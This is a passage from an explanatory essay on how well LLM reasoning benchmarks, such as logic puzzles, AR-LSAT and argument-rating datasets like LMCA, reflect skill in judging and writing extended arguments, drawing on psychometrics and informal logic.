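|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| One knowledge test and one reasoning test | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Assuming that each test measures a separate ability helped account for the scores slightly more when both tests were reasoning tests than when one was a reasoning test and the other a knowledge test. By this measure, the reasoning tests had no more in common with each other than with the knowledge tests.

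The last row shows that the method can detect a difference. Refusal tests reward a model for turning down harmful requests, while over-refusal tests penalise it for turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, which makes these abilities unusually easy to tell apart. The method might miss a subtler difference between deduction and knowledge, partly because both sets of predictions already use the difficulty of each question, and difficulty accounts for much of the variation in which answers are right.

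Correlations can also show that a test is mislabelled. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but ranking models by their accuracy on it gave an order closer to that of the reasoning tests than to that of other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons carelessly about what follows from the text.

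### Shared scoring formats

Tests can also give similar rankings because they have the same format. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how closely each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests agreed. Sharing a scoring format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they divided the tests only by whether a language model marked the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

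This evidence is weaker than it appears. In this comparison, language models marked only refusal tests, so the regression had little information to separate the effect of the marking from the effect of the subject. Only one refusal test used multiple-choice questions, so it is limited evidence, but it ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. Its correlation with AR-LSAT was 0.50.

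Format also can't fully explain why reasoning and knowledge tests rank models similarly, since multiple-choice tests and tests with short exact answers did not form clearly separate groups. Format matters more when comparing these tests with extended arguments. A script can mark puzzles, but essays need a person or a language model to mark them, so the rankings could differ because of the marking even if both tasks drew on the same ability.

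### A general factor in model scores

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many tests regardless of what each one measures. They suggest that future work subtract the main pattern shared by all the scores and then check whether scores on reasoning tests still correlate. Without that analysis, their results do not show whether there is a reasoning ability distinct from general ability.

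Psychologists study this kind of pattern with factor analysis, which explains scores on many tests through a smaller number of hidden quantities, called factors. With *k* factors, a model's score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ₁*f*₁ + … + *L*ᵢₖ*f*ₖ + *e*ᵢ

where each *f* is the model's level on one factor, each *L* is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is the part of the score that is specific to the test or due to error. A factor on which nearly every test depends strongly is called a general factor.

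Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Three tasks are close to the benchmarks described earlier: formal fallacies (judging whether an argument is valid), logical deduction (putting objects in order from clues) and web of lies (working out who is telling the truth). The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. In the simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In an earlier study that Kearns reviews, Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor in 591 models and called it "Artificial General Ability".

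Kearns argues that this factor is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. After controlling for model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The single dominant factor also disappeared in Kearns's preferred analysis, where the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

Size is clearly part of the explanation, but the disappearance of the dominant factor is weak evidence of that. Kearns both added model size to the analysis and transformed the scores so that they could follow an S-shaped curve. With the transformation alone, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with both changes. The number of parameters also explained less than half of the variation in the original general factor. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is substantial, so models of the same size must differ in other ways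 that affect many tasks, such as the amount and quality of their training data.

Logic tasks also varied in how well results on other tasks predicted them. Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted its highest scores from the models' results on the rest. On the transformed scale, the average squared error was 0.10 for logical deduction, 0.86 for formal fallacies and 4.84 for web of lies. Web of lies also correlated at only 0.11 with a task on sports. Some of this may be noise, because each web of lies question has two options, and luck largely determines the order of models that score near 50%.

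Correlations tend to be lower among models of similar size. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models ranked similarly on two Chinese entailment tests, and scores on two maths tests had a correlation of 0.855. But scores on SIQA, a commonsense test about social situations, had correlations of only 0.2 and 0.058 with those on two other commonsense tests. The general factor is therefore most useful for comparing very different models, when it is often already obvious which is better.

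The tasks in Kearns's data, like most of the tests that Desai and colleagues ran, involved no written reasoning, because the software took whichever option each model gave the highest probability. Reasoning models gain far more on some tasks than on others, as the results on large zebra puzzles showed, so the correlations could differ when models reason before answering.

### Predicting the order but not the level

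A strong general factor can support the claim that logic scores are informative. Suppose that scores on two tasks follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.64, the average in Kearns's data. Of two models picked at random, the one that is better at the first task will also be better at the second about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.48, the figure is about 67%. Someone choosing a model for another task with only logic scores should therefore usually choose the one with the higher score.

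The same factor makes it harder to claim that the logic test measures logic. If a trivia quiz would rank the models just as well, the logic score is a useful sign of general quality, but the deduction in the test may contribute nothing to the prediction.

A correlation also leaves open how good a model is at the second task. Imagine three models with these scores, in percent:

| Model | Puzzles | Arguments |
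|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 20 |
| C | 98 | 30 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so every *d* in Spearman's formula is zero and the rank correlation is 1. But model C solves almost every puzzle and fails on most of the arguments. The rank correlation would also be 1 if the argument scores were 70, 80 and 90, so it doesn't show whether the best puzzle solver is good at arguments or only less bad than the others.

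Using the scores themselves instead of the ranks doesn't solve the problem. The ordinary correlation between the puzzle and argument scores is 0.9995, and a straight line fitted to the three models predicts that a model with a perfect puzzle score would get about 31% on arguments. But fitting that line requires the argument scores, and we could not have guessed from the puzzle scores alone how low they would be. Once models score near the maximum on the puzzle test, their puzzle scores can't predict even the order of their argument scores.

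A correlation between two scores also doesn't show that improving one would improve the other. Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are usually older and have had more practice. Similarly, a larger model with better training data may do better on both puzzles and arguments, even if training on puzzles wouldn't improve its arguments.

### Starting from a theory of reasoning

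It is hard to tell whether a correlation is too high or too low without some idea of what it should be. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes that researchers work this out before they build a benchmark, using a nomological network, which is a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. For people, an established theory links reasoning to tasks such as syllogisms and continuing sequences, and predicts that those who reason well usually have good working memory too.

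Researchers would build tests for each task, combine them into a reasoning score, and check whether its correlations match the theory. In Freiesleben's example, the score should rise with working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. The theory also includes a general factor, so some correlation between different abilities doesn't mean a test is bad. Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same label correlated no more strongly than tests with different labels, which is more worrying.

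Kearns and Freiesleben disagree about whether to start from a theory of human abilities. Kearns thinks this is misguided, because people don't have parameter counts that predict their scores, and would rather infer models' abilities from their results. Freiesleben accepts that models may be organised differently, but wants "reasoning" to keep the meaning it has when we talk about people, because otherwise readers will draw conclusions from the word that the test doesn't support.

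Factors derived only from benchmark scores can't represent an ability that none of the benchmarks test. Starting from a theory of human abilities avoids this problem, but if models don't fit the theory's predictions, researchers can't easily tell whether the theory is wrong or the tests are flawed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since methods for validating them are still immature.

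Freiesleben's approach seems the better starting point for assessing the claim that a model reasons well in general, because it requires researchers to say what the claim includes. Freiesleben notes that we expect a person who reasons well to be able to handle a complex legal case. By that standard, a set of reasoning tests should include extended arguments, but neither Kearns nor Desai and colleagues tested models on writing or judging one. The direct tests described later address how far rankings on judging arguments agree with general rankings.

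### The LSAT as a test of people

The LSAT has stronger evidence of validity. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the exam, has checked since its introduction whether scores predict students' average grades in their first year of law school. LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* covers the most recent studies. They provide evidence of predictive validity, which is how well a test predicts something that matters outside it. This evidence is also relevant to extended argument, since first-year law exams typically ask students to write arguments about the facts of a case.

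Manhattan Review, a test-preparation company, reports in *The LSAT as a Predictor of Success in Law School* that one LSAC study found a correlation of 0.41 between LSAT scores and first-year law school grades, compared with 0.26 for college grades. LSAT scores therefore account for about 17% of the variation in first-year grades (0.41² ≈ 0.17). The relationship is probably stronger among all applicants, because law schools select partly on LSAT scores and so admit students with fairly similar scores.

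In August 2024, LSAC removed the LSAT's logic games section, the source of AR-LSAT's questions. Verdict's *Big Change to the LSAT May Alleviate Time Pressure for Some Takers* (2023) reports that the change followed a legal settlement. The head of LSAC said that a second section of short-argument questions would replace the games and "assess the same deductive reasoning skills".

LSAC's *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT* gives the evidence for removing the logic games. The mean score of 218,243 test takers was 150.82 with the games and 150.83 without them, on a scale from 120 to 180. Nearly equal means are weak evidence, because large gains for some people could offset large losses for others. But LSAC also found that most scores changed by no more than one point, and that the new format had "virtually the same predictive validity" for first-year grades.

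The logic games added almost nothing to the prediction once the exam included enough questions on short arguments and reading. This suggests that people who did well on the games generally also did well on the other sections, which made the games largely redundant but not necessarily a bad test of people.

We can't assume the same of language models. A conventional solver, given the rules in a formal notation, could answer every logic game without being able to write a paragraph, let alone a legal argument. The LSAT's record depends on nobody like that taking the exam. A language model that calls a solver, or that has been trained heavily on puzzles, may fall between the solver and a law student.

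Models may also have memorised some of the questions, since AR-LSAT uses exams from 1991 to 2016. Law-school applicants practise on old exams too, but the test they take has new questions.

To validate the LSAT for models, researchers would have to repeat LSAC's work with models as the test takers. They could give many models unpublished LSAT questions and first-year law exams, and have law teachers mark the exam answers without knowing which model wrote them. The correlation between LSAT scores and exam marks would show whether the LSAT predicts which models write better legal arguments, and the marks would show whether the best of those arguments are any good.

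## What an extended argument contains that the test items lack

Even a perfect test of deduction would tell us little about skill in argument if arguing consisted mostly of other things. Philosophers who study how people argue in newspapers, courtrooms and parliaments have described many of those other things, and most of them appear even in a single paragraph. Here is one about an imaginary town:

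> Westbrook should make its buses free. Fares cover only a fifth of what the buses cost to run, so the town would lose little by giving them up. When Harley, a town of similar size, scrapped its fares two years ago, the number of passengers rose by a third. Dr Osei, who has studied city transport for twenty years, expects the same to happen here. Free buses would also be fairer, because people without cars often have no other way to get to work or the hospital. Some drivers complain that they would be paying for a service they never use. But we all pay for schools, whether or not we have children.

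### Finding the premises

Most deduction items state every premise the solver needs, whereas the reader of an extended argument has to work out what the premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* calls this standardising an argument, which includes removing digressions, clarifying vague claims and writing down what the arguer left out.

The first sentence is the conclusion. The writer supports it with three reasons: the low cost, the extra passengers and fairness. Harley's experience and Dr Osei's forecast in turn support the claim about passengers. A long argument can have hundreds of premises in many such layers.

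The step from Harley to free buses in Westbrook also needs unstated premises. Scrapping fares must have caused the rise in Harley, Westbrook must be likely to respond in the same way, and extra bus travel must be worth paying for. It is hard to know how strong to make these premises. "Whatever happens in one town happens in every town of its size" would justify the inference from Harley to Westbrook, but it is plainly false. Many logicians follow a principle of charity by supplying the weakest premise that supports the inference, such as "Westbrook would probably respond much as Harley did".

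There is no agreed method for identifying an argument's missing premises. The philosopher Trudy Govier asks in *The Problem of Missing Premises* which arguments have missing premises and how we can tell what they are, and concludes that "none of these questions have been answered". The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task offers two candidate premises, so a model only has to recognise the right one.

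A reader also has to interpret the wording before applying any logic. A fifth of the running costs may be a small sum or as much as the town spends on road repairs, so "lose little" could be false even if the figure is right. "The same" could mean a rise of a third or a rise of any size.

### Toulmin's six parts

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed dividing arguments into six parts instead of just premises and conclusion. *Evaluating Arguments Based On Toulmin's Scheme* reproduces Toulmin's own example, about a man called Harry. The table shows it next to one step of the bus argument.

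| Part | Toulmin's example | Bus argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | Free buses would carry more passengers in Westbrook |
| Grounds | Harry was born in Bermuda | Passenger numbers rose in Harley after it scrapped fares |
| Warrant (what links the grounds to the claim) | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Similar towns generally respond to fares in similar ways |
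| Backing (support for the warrant) | Statutes and other legal provisions | Records from other towns that scrapped fares |
| Qualifier (how firmly the claim holds) | Presumably | Probably |
| Rebuttal (what would defeat the claim) | Both his parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalised American | Harley also added new bus routes that year |

The writer gives the claim and the grounds, and leaves the reader to supply the rest. A typical generated item gives a claim to check, the grounds ("Bob is big") and the warrant ("Big people are rough"). It needs no backing, because the solver has to accept the rule, and usually no qualifier or rebuttal, because the rule has no exceptions. But people in Westbrook would probably argue about these missing parts. They might ask where the figure of a fifth came from, or whether any other town had tried free buses and given up.

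### Schemes and critical questions

Toulmin's layout is the same for every argument, but different kinds of argument go wrong in different ways. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno compiled 96 argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning. Logicians usually pair each scheme with critical questions that anyone making a good argument of that kind must be able to answer.

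For an appeal to authority, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six:

1. How credible is the authority?
2. Is this person an authority in the relevant field?
3. What did they assert that implies the claim?
4. Can we trust them?
5. Is the claim consistent with what other experts assert?
6. Is their assertion based on evidence?

Dr Osei has studied transport in cities, which may not tell us much about a small town. Dr Osei's evidence could be a bigger problem. If Dr Osei based the forecast only on what happened in Harley, the writer has presented one piece of evidence as two.

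The reply to the drivers is an argument by analogy, so it depends mainly on whether schools and buses are alike in a relevant way. They may be, if drivers gain from emptier roads much as people without children gain from living among educated neighbours. But a driver could answer that children have to go to school, while nobody has to take a bus. Judging relevance here is much harder than seeing that "the sun rises every day" has no bearing on a politician's merits, and it can't be done from the form of the argument.

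### Weighing reasons and answering objections

Even if a reader accepts every premise and finds them all relevant, the conclusion doesn't follow as it does in a syllogism. Some logicians call such an argument conductive, meaning that it collects reasons that may be sufficient together though none is decisive alone. In a murder trial, for instance, the reasons might be a witness's statement that the defendant fired the gun, a ballistics report showing that the defendant owned it, and an email threatening the victim.

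Two careful readers could agree on all the facts about Westbrook and still disagree about the buses, because one cares more about keeping taxes low. Test designers who need one correct answer tend to leave such cases out, as the PASCAL organisers did when they discarded pairs their annotators disagreed about.

The philosopher Ralph Johnson holds that premises and a conclusion are only the core of an argument, which isn't complete until the arguer has dealt with objections and alternatives. The Westbrook writer answers one objection but overlooks another that may be stronger, which is that the same money could pay for more frequent buses, and these might do more for people without cars. To criticise the writer for this, a reader has to think of something that isn't in the text, whereas nothing outside the text can affect the answer to a zebra puzzle.

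Key terms can also change meaning. When the writer calls free buses "fairer", she means that people who need to travel would be able to. For the drivers, fairness means that people pay for what they use. The difference is easy to see in one paragraph, but in a forty-page report, the author might define fairness as access on page 2 and conclude on page 30 that a new tax is "fair" to drivers. Each page could seem reasonable by itself, and a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them.

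### Defeasible reasoning and attack graphs

The prediction about passengers is defeasible, meaning that new information could overturn it. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, such as a survey in which Westbrook's residents say they wouldn't use the buses more. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If Harley added new routes when it scrapped fares, the rise there is no longer good evidence about fares, though free buses might still attract passengers.

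In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work out which arguments survive such attacks. Dung's method ignores what the arguments are about and treats them as points in a graph, with an arrow from each argument to any that it attacks. Consider three arguments:

- **A:** Passenger numbers rose in Harley after it scrapped fares, so free buses attract passengers.
- **B:** Harley added new routes at the same time, so the rise tells us nothing about fares.
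- **C:** The council's records show that the new routes opened a year later, so B is mistaken.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. In the definitions given by *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), a set of arguments defends an argument if it contains an attacker of each of that argument's attackers. To find the arguments we should accept, we start with the empty set and repeatedly replace it with everything that the current set defends:

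1. Nothing attacks C, so even the empty set defends it. We accept C.
2. A's only attacker is B, and C attacks B. The set {C} therefore defends A, and we accept A and C.
3. Another round adds nothing. B stays out because nothing we have accepted attacks C.

A and C therefore stand. Logicians say that C reinstates A. If someone then shows that the council's records are unreliable, and nobody has an answer, C falls, B stands and A falls again. If two experts contradict each other and there are no other arguments, the method accepts neither.

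The calculation is simple once we have the graph, but drawing the graph is difficult. Someone has to find the arguments in the text, see that B bears on A, and decide whether B's attack on A is strong enough to count.

### The witness-testimony benchmark

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, built a test from such graphs. Each prompt tells the model to believe witnesses unless someone testifies that they are lying. In the simplest case, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying, so the model should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, Alice's statement is reinstated.

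In the linear cases, the witnesses form a single chain, and the answer is yes if the number of witnesses is odd. In the branching cases, several chains lead to the first witness, and the answer is yes only if every chain has an even number of accusers. A program varies the names and statements and calculates the answer.

The researchers tested seven models in January 2025. The table shows results for the six that took the full test. The last column is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

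| Model | Linear, accuracy (%) | Branching, accuracy (%) | Branching, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3 | 86.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 51.8 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6 | 46.5 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3 | 58.5 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8 | 33.6 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.4 | 74.6 | 21.1 |

The correlation is the better guide to the branching cases, because the correct answer is yes in only about 9% of them. A model that always answered no would be right 91% of the time, more often than any of the six models. GPT-4o got about 95% of the yes cases right but only about 48% of the no cases. It seemed to start by treating the first witness in the text as truthful. When Steging and colleagues shuffled the statements, so that this witness usually no longer came first, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.4%.

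The seventh model was o1-preview, a reasoning model, which answered all 75 of its linear prompts correctly. It made 22 mistakes on 262 branching prompts that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, and in each one it treated a witness as credible when it should not have.

The rule in the prompt is loosely worded. Once Bob has called Alice a liar, there is testimony that she is lying, whatever Charlie says about Bob. A literal reader could therefore answer no in every case with two or more witnesses. This reading can't explain most of the errors, though, because the models usually erred by answering yes. In the linear cases, a model can also take a shortcut by counting the witnesses, and o1-preview sometimes noticed this.

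These scores are now out of date, but the benchmark shows that a generated test with exact answers can include at least one feature of real argument, the defeat and reinstatement of conclusions. It does this by holding everything else fixed, so that every accusation succeeds unless someone discredits the accuser, and no witness is more credible than another.

Newer tests add more of the missing features. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) builds arguments from premises and rules, distinguishes attacks on a premise, a conclusion and an inference, and lets some arguments outrank others. Most of its problems are in symbols, so a model doesn't have to find the argument in ordinary prose. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 18 models tested, solved 82.4% of the 1,440 problems, but only 57.5% of those that asked where a claim's support fails and what defeats it. The 18 included no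 Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary ones. In *DeFAb* (2026), another generated test of defeasible reasoning, six recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 74% of attempts (2,978 of 4,032).

### How errors add up over a long argument

Length is a separate difficulty. As with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, if each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, independently and with no corrections, the probability that the whole argument is right is

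*p*^*n*

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.37. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% accuracy per step, the result falls below one half at 69 steps. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that language models become unreliable over long outputs, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts.

Real arguments break these assumptions, which can make them more or less reliable than the formula predicts. They can be more reliable because they often give more than one reason for a conclusion. If the three reasons for free buses were independent and each had a 70% chance of being good, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was good (1 − 0.3³), although one might not be enough to justify the policy. Writers can also reread their drafts and fix mistakes.

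Errors also tend to occur together, so more long tasks are free of errors than if errors were independent. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave models software jobs separately and in linked chains of 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate jobs. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 35% of the chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because the marking didn't check every job in a chain. Wan and colleagues also think a model that succeeds at the early jobs in a chain tends to succeed at the later ones. In ArgGYM, too, models got every part of an answer right more often than they would have with independent errors.

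An argument can go wrong more often than the formula predicts when one mistake leads to others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn. The more of a model's earlier answers they replaced with wrong ones, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They marked only the latest addition, so a wrong earlier total did not itself count as an error. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. A reader who misunderstands "fair" on page 2 could likewise misjudge everything that depends on it.

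An argument can fail even if each of its steps is acceptable, for example because the word "fair" changes meaning partway through a forty-page report. The work of checking for contradictions also grows faster than the text, since 100 claims make 4,950 pairs. We therefore can't infer how well a model would handle a long argument from its accuracy on short items, even if each item closely resembled one step.

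### Do short items test a necessary component?

The best defence of short items is that they isolate a skill every argument requires. A reader who can't tell whether a conclusion follows from two stated premises can hardly judge an argument built from dozens of such steps. On this view, a low score shows that a model lacks something essential, even though a high score was not meant to prove skill in argument. The cause of a failure is also easier to find in a short item than in an essay.

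The strongest support for this defence is natural language deductivism, the theory that every ordinary argument is deductively valid once we add the right unstated premise. For the bus argument, that premise could be "If Harley gained passengers, Westbrook will too." The conclusion may still be doubtful, but only because the added premise is doubtful. If the theory is right, every step of every argument involves deduction.

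Many philosophers disagree. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, described the old view that good reasoning must be deductively valid as "now thoroughly discredited", and Johnson considers deductivism artificial. Even if we accept the theory, it is a weaker defence of the benchmarks than it seems, because once we add the premise about Harley and Westbrook, the deduction takes one trivial step. All the difficulty lies in deciding whether to believe the premise, which deduction items don't test.

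Evidence from people also weakens the claim that a low score means an essential ability is missing. In one study, academic mathematicians solved less than half of the abstract card problems, yet they construct long proofs for a living. People can therefore argue well without passing a particular abstract test of whether they see what follows, though the ability itself may be necessary.

Being good at single steps of inference also doesn't guarantee success on larger tasks. Deveci and colleagues compared 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting. All scored between 81.7% and 85.5% on LogicBench, which tests single steps, but their scores on ArgGYM ranged from 1.3% to 39.3%. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ArgGYM. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that involve changing a set of arguments, for example to defeat a claim, but only from 16.4% to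 26.6% on tasks that mostly involve analysing a set. On Belief-R, which tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence calls for it, its score stayed at about 50%, and it still almost never made the revisions it should have. This was one training run on a small model, but it suggests that even closely related parts of arguing can improve separately.

The defence works best for easy items. If a model often fails to apply a plainly stated rule, and neither the answer format nor a faulty label explains the failures, we have good reason to doubt its judgement of longer arguments. But leading models now rarely fail such items. The harder versions that still distinguish between these models mostly test search, which a reader of the Westbrook paragraph would hardly need.

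## Direct tests of argument evaluation and writing

Tests that give models whole arguments to judge, criticise or answer mostly use people's judgements as the standard, because no program can calculate whether an objection to a moral theory is good. A score therefore depends partly on who those people are.

### Rating critiques in LMCA

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of texts that each defend a position, with expert-rated critiques of them. A model rates the same critiques and is scored on how closely its ratings match the experts'. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version with 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

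Experts may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but they can often agree on whether a particular objection to it works. If Alice defends utilitarianism only for finite cases, an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant, whatever we think of the theory. Each critique therefore gets seven ratings between 0 and 1:

- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
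- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue:** whether it keeps to one objection.
- **Overall:** how good it is, starting from centrality multiplied by strength and adjusting for the rest.

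One position recommends approval voting, in which people can vote for any number of candidates, partly because it lets them vote honestly. One critique of this position is that someone who likes A and B but hates C should vote only for A if C has no chance of winning. The raters considered this almost entirely correct, but it addresses only one of approval voting's several advantages. One rater gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are close, at about 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall. Raters often differ in how they split a fault between centrality and strength, so the scoring uses only the product.

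Some LSAT questions ask which statement, if true, would refute an argument. Cooper and colleagues point out that such questions test a yes-or-no version of centrality. The questions don't test strength, because the candidate doesn't have to judge whether the statement is true.

### Two critiques of a valid argument

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't entail a conclusion about what someone ought to do. One position in LMCA tries to refute them with this argument:

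1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like statements of fact. According to two of the critiques, it is valid, but one of the premises is really a claim about what people ought to do.

The first critique picks premise 1 because that premise contains the word "ought". But premise 1 only reports a belief, and someone could accept it while thinking Bertie has no duty to marry anyone. The second critique picks premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then we ought to do whatever she believes we ought to do, and that is a moral claim. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1.

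A test of validity can't distinguish between these critiques, since both are right about validity. Telling which is better requires understanding the difference between reporting a belief and endorsing it. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 overall, on the grounds that premise 1 "smuggles in normative content".

One of the paper's two scoring rules measures the distance between a model's ratings and an expert's. If the expert found the critique reasonably clear, the loss is

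0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

where Δ is the difference between the two ratings. For the first critique, Opus 4 gave 1 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, while Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave 1, 0 and 0. They agreed on clarity, dead weight and single issue. The loss is therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, where 1 is the worst possible. GPT-5, the best model tested for the 2025 paper, had an average loss of 0.211.

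### How far the experts agree

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the early version. On the 209 that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was therefore clearly but not hugely further from Cooper's ratings than a second expert was.

For a closer check, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. The raters' initial ratings differed from the average of their revised ratings by 0.081 to 0.127, and GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. This comparison slightly favours the people, because the average was made from their ratings.

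Most of the large disagreements shrank after the raters talked, often because they had read a text differently, but a few remained. One was over a critique of the position that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have taken this objection into account.

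The agreement shows that a small group can apply a detailed rubric fairly consistently. Other philosophers might still choose different standards, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

### Puzzle solvers as judges of arguments

The second scoring rule compares critiques of the same position. If the expert gives one critique 0.9 and another 0.2, a model that rates the worse one higher gets an error of 0.7, and a model that rates them equally gets 0.35. The average error was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for GPT-5.

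Cooper and colleagues found that newer and larger models were usually better judges, and that the order of the models broadly matched other general rankings. This is what we would expect if a general factor affects most scores. But success on puzzles was a poor guide to at least one comparison. Three of the models also appear in Lin and colleagues' results for ZebraLogic:

| Model | ZebraLogic puzzles solved | Ranking error on LMCA (lower is better) |
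|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0% | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0.146 |

The reasoning model o1 solved more than twice as many puzzles as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but was no better at judging critiques on LMCA. The margins of error on LMCA are about 0.02, so the two may be equally good judges. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation between solving puzzles and judging critiques.

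The 2025 paper also compared ten models with and without "thinking", the long reasoning that reasoning models learn to write. Thinking reduced the error for six of them, increased it for three and made no difference for one. The error never changed by more than 0.015. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly on maths and coding, and that it doesn't generalise to philosophical questions.

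This result is only limited evidence against transfer, because the standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without "thinking" could write out their reasoning. It suggests that long reasoning added little to an ordinary chain of thought, not that reasoning was useless.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later compared ratings given after a chain of thought with immediate ratings. Writing out its reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error by almost a quarter, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open model, the error fell only from 0.1082 to 0.0997. The gain for Opus 4.8 is larger than those in the 2025 tests, but the two conditions also differ more than they did in those tests. We therefore can't tell whether newer models use long reasoning on arguments better than older ones did.

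### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger version of LMCA, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The team, from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, combines LMCA with two other tests into a single index from 0 (random guessing) to 100. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the other two tests for 20% each.

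The LMCA part now uses a different score. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, it is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Like the correlations between benchmarks, it doesn't depend on how high or low the ratings are overall, so a model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would lose no points. The team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

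ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the probability of A, and another the probability of both A and B. The second estimate should not be higher, since A and B can't both be true unless A is. The index uses 567 constraints that people have checked. Inconsistency is good evidence of a problem, but a model that always answered 50% would pass the example above, so consistency is only weak evidence of good judgement.

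DTBench has 407 scored multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Some, for example, involve an agent whose choice is evidence about what copies of it will choose. According to Epoch AI, each question has an objectively correct answer, and guessing would score 40%.

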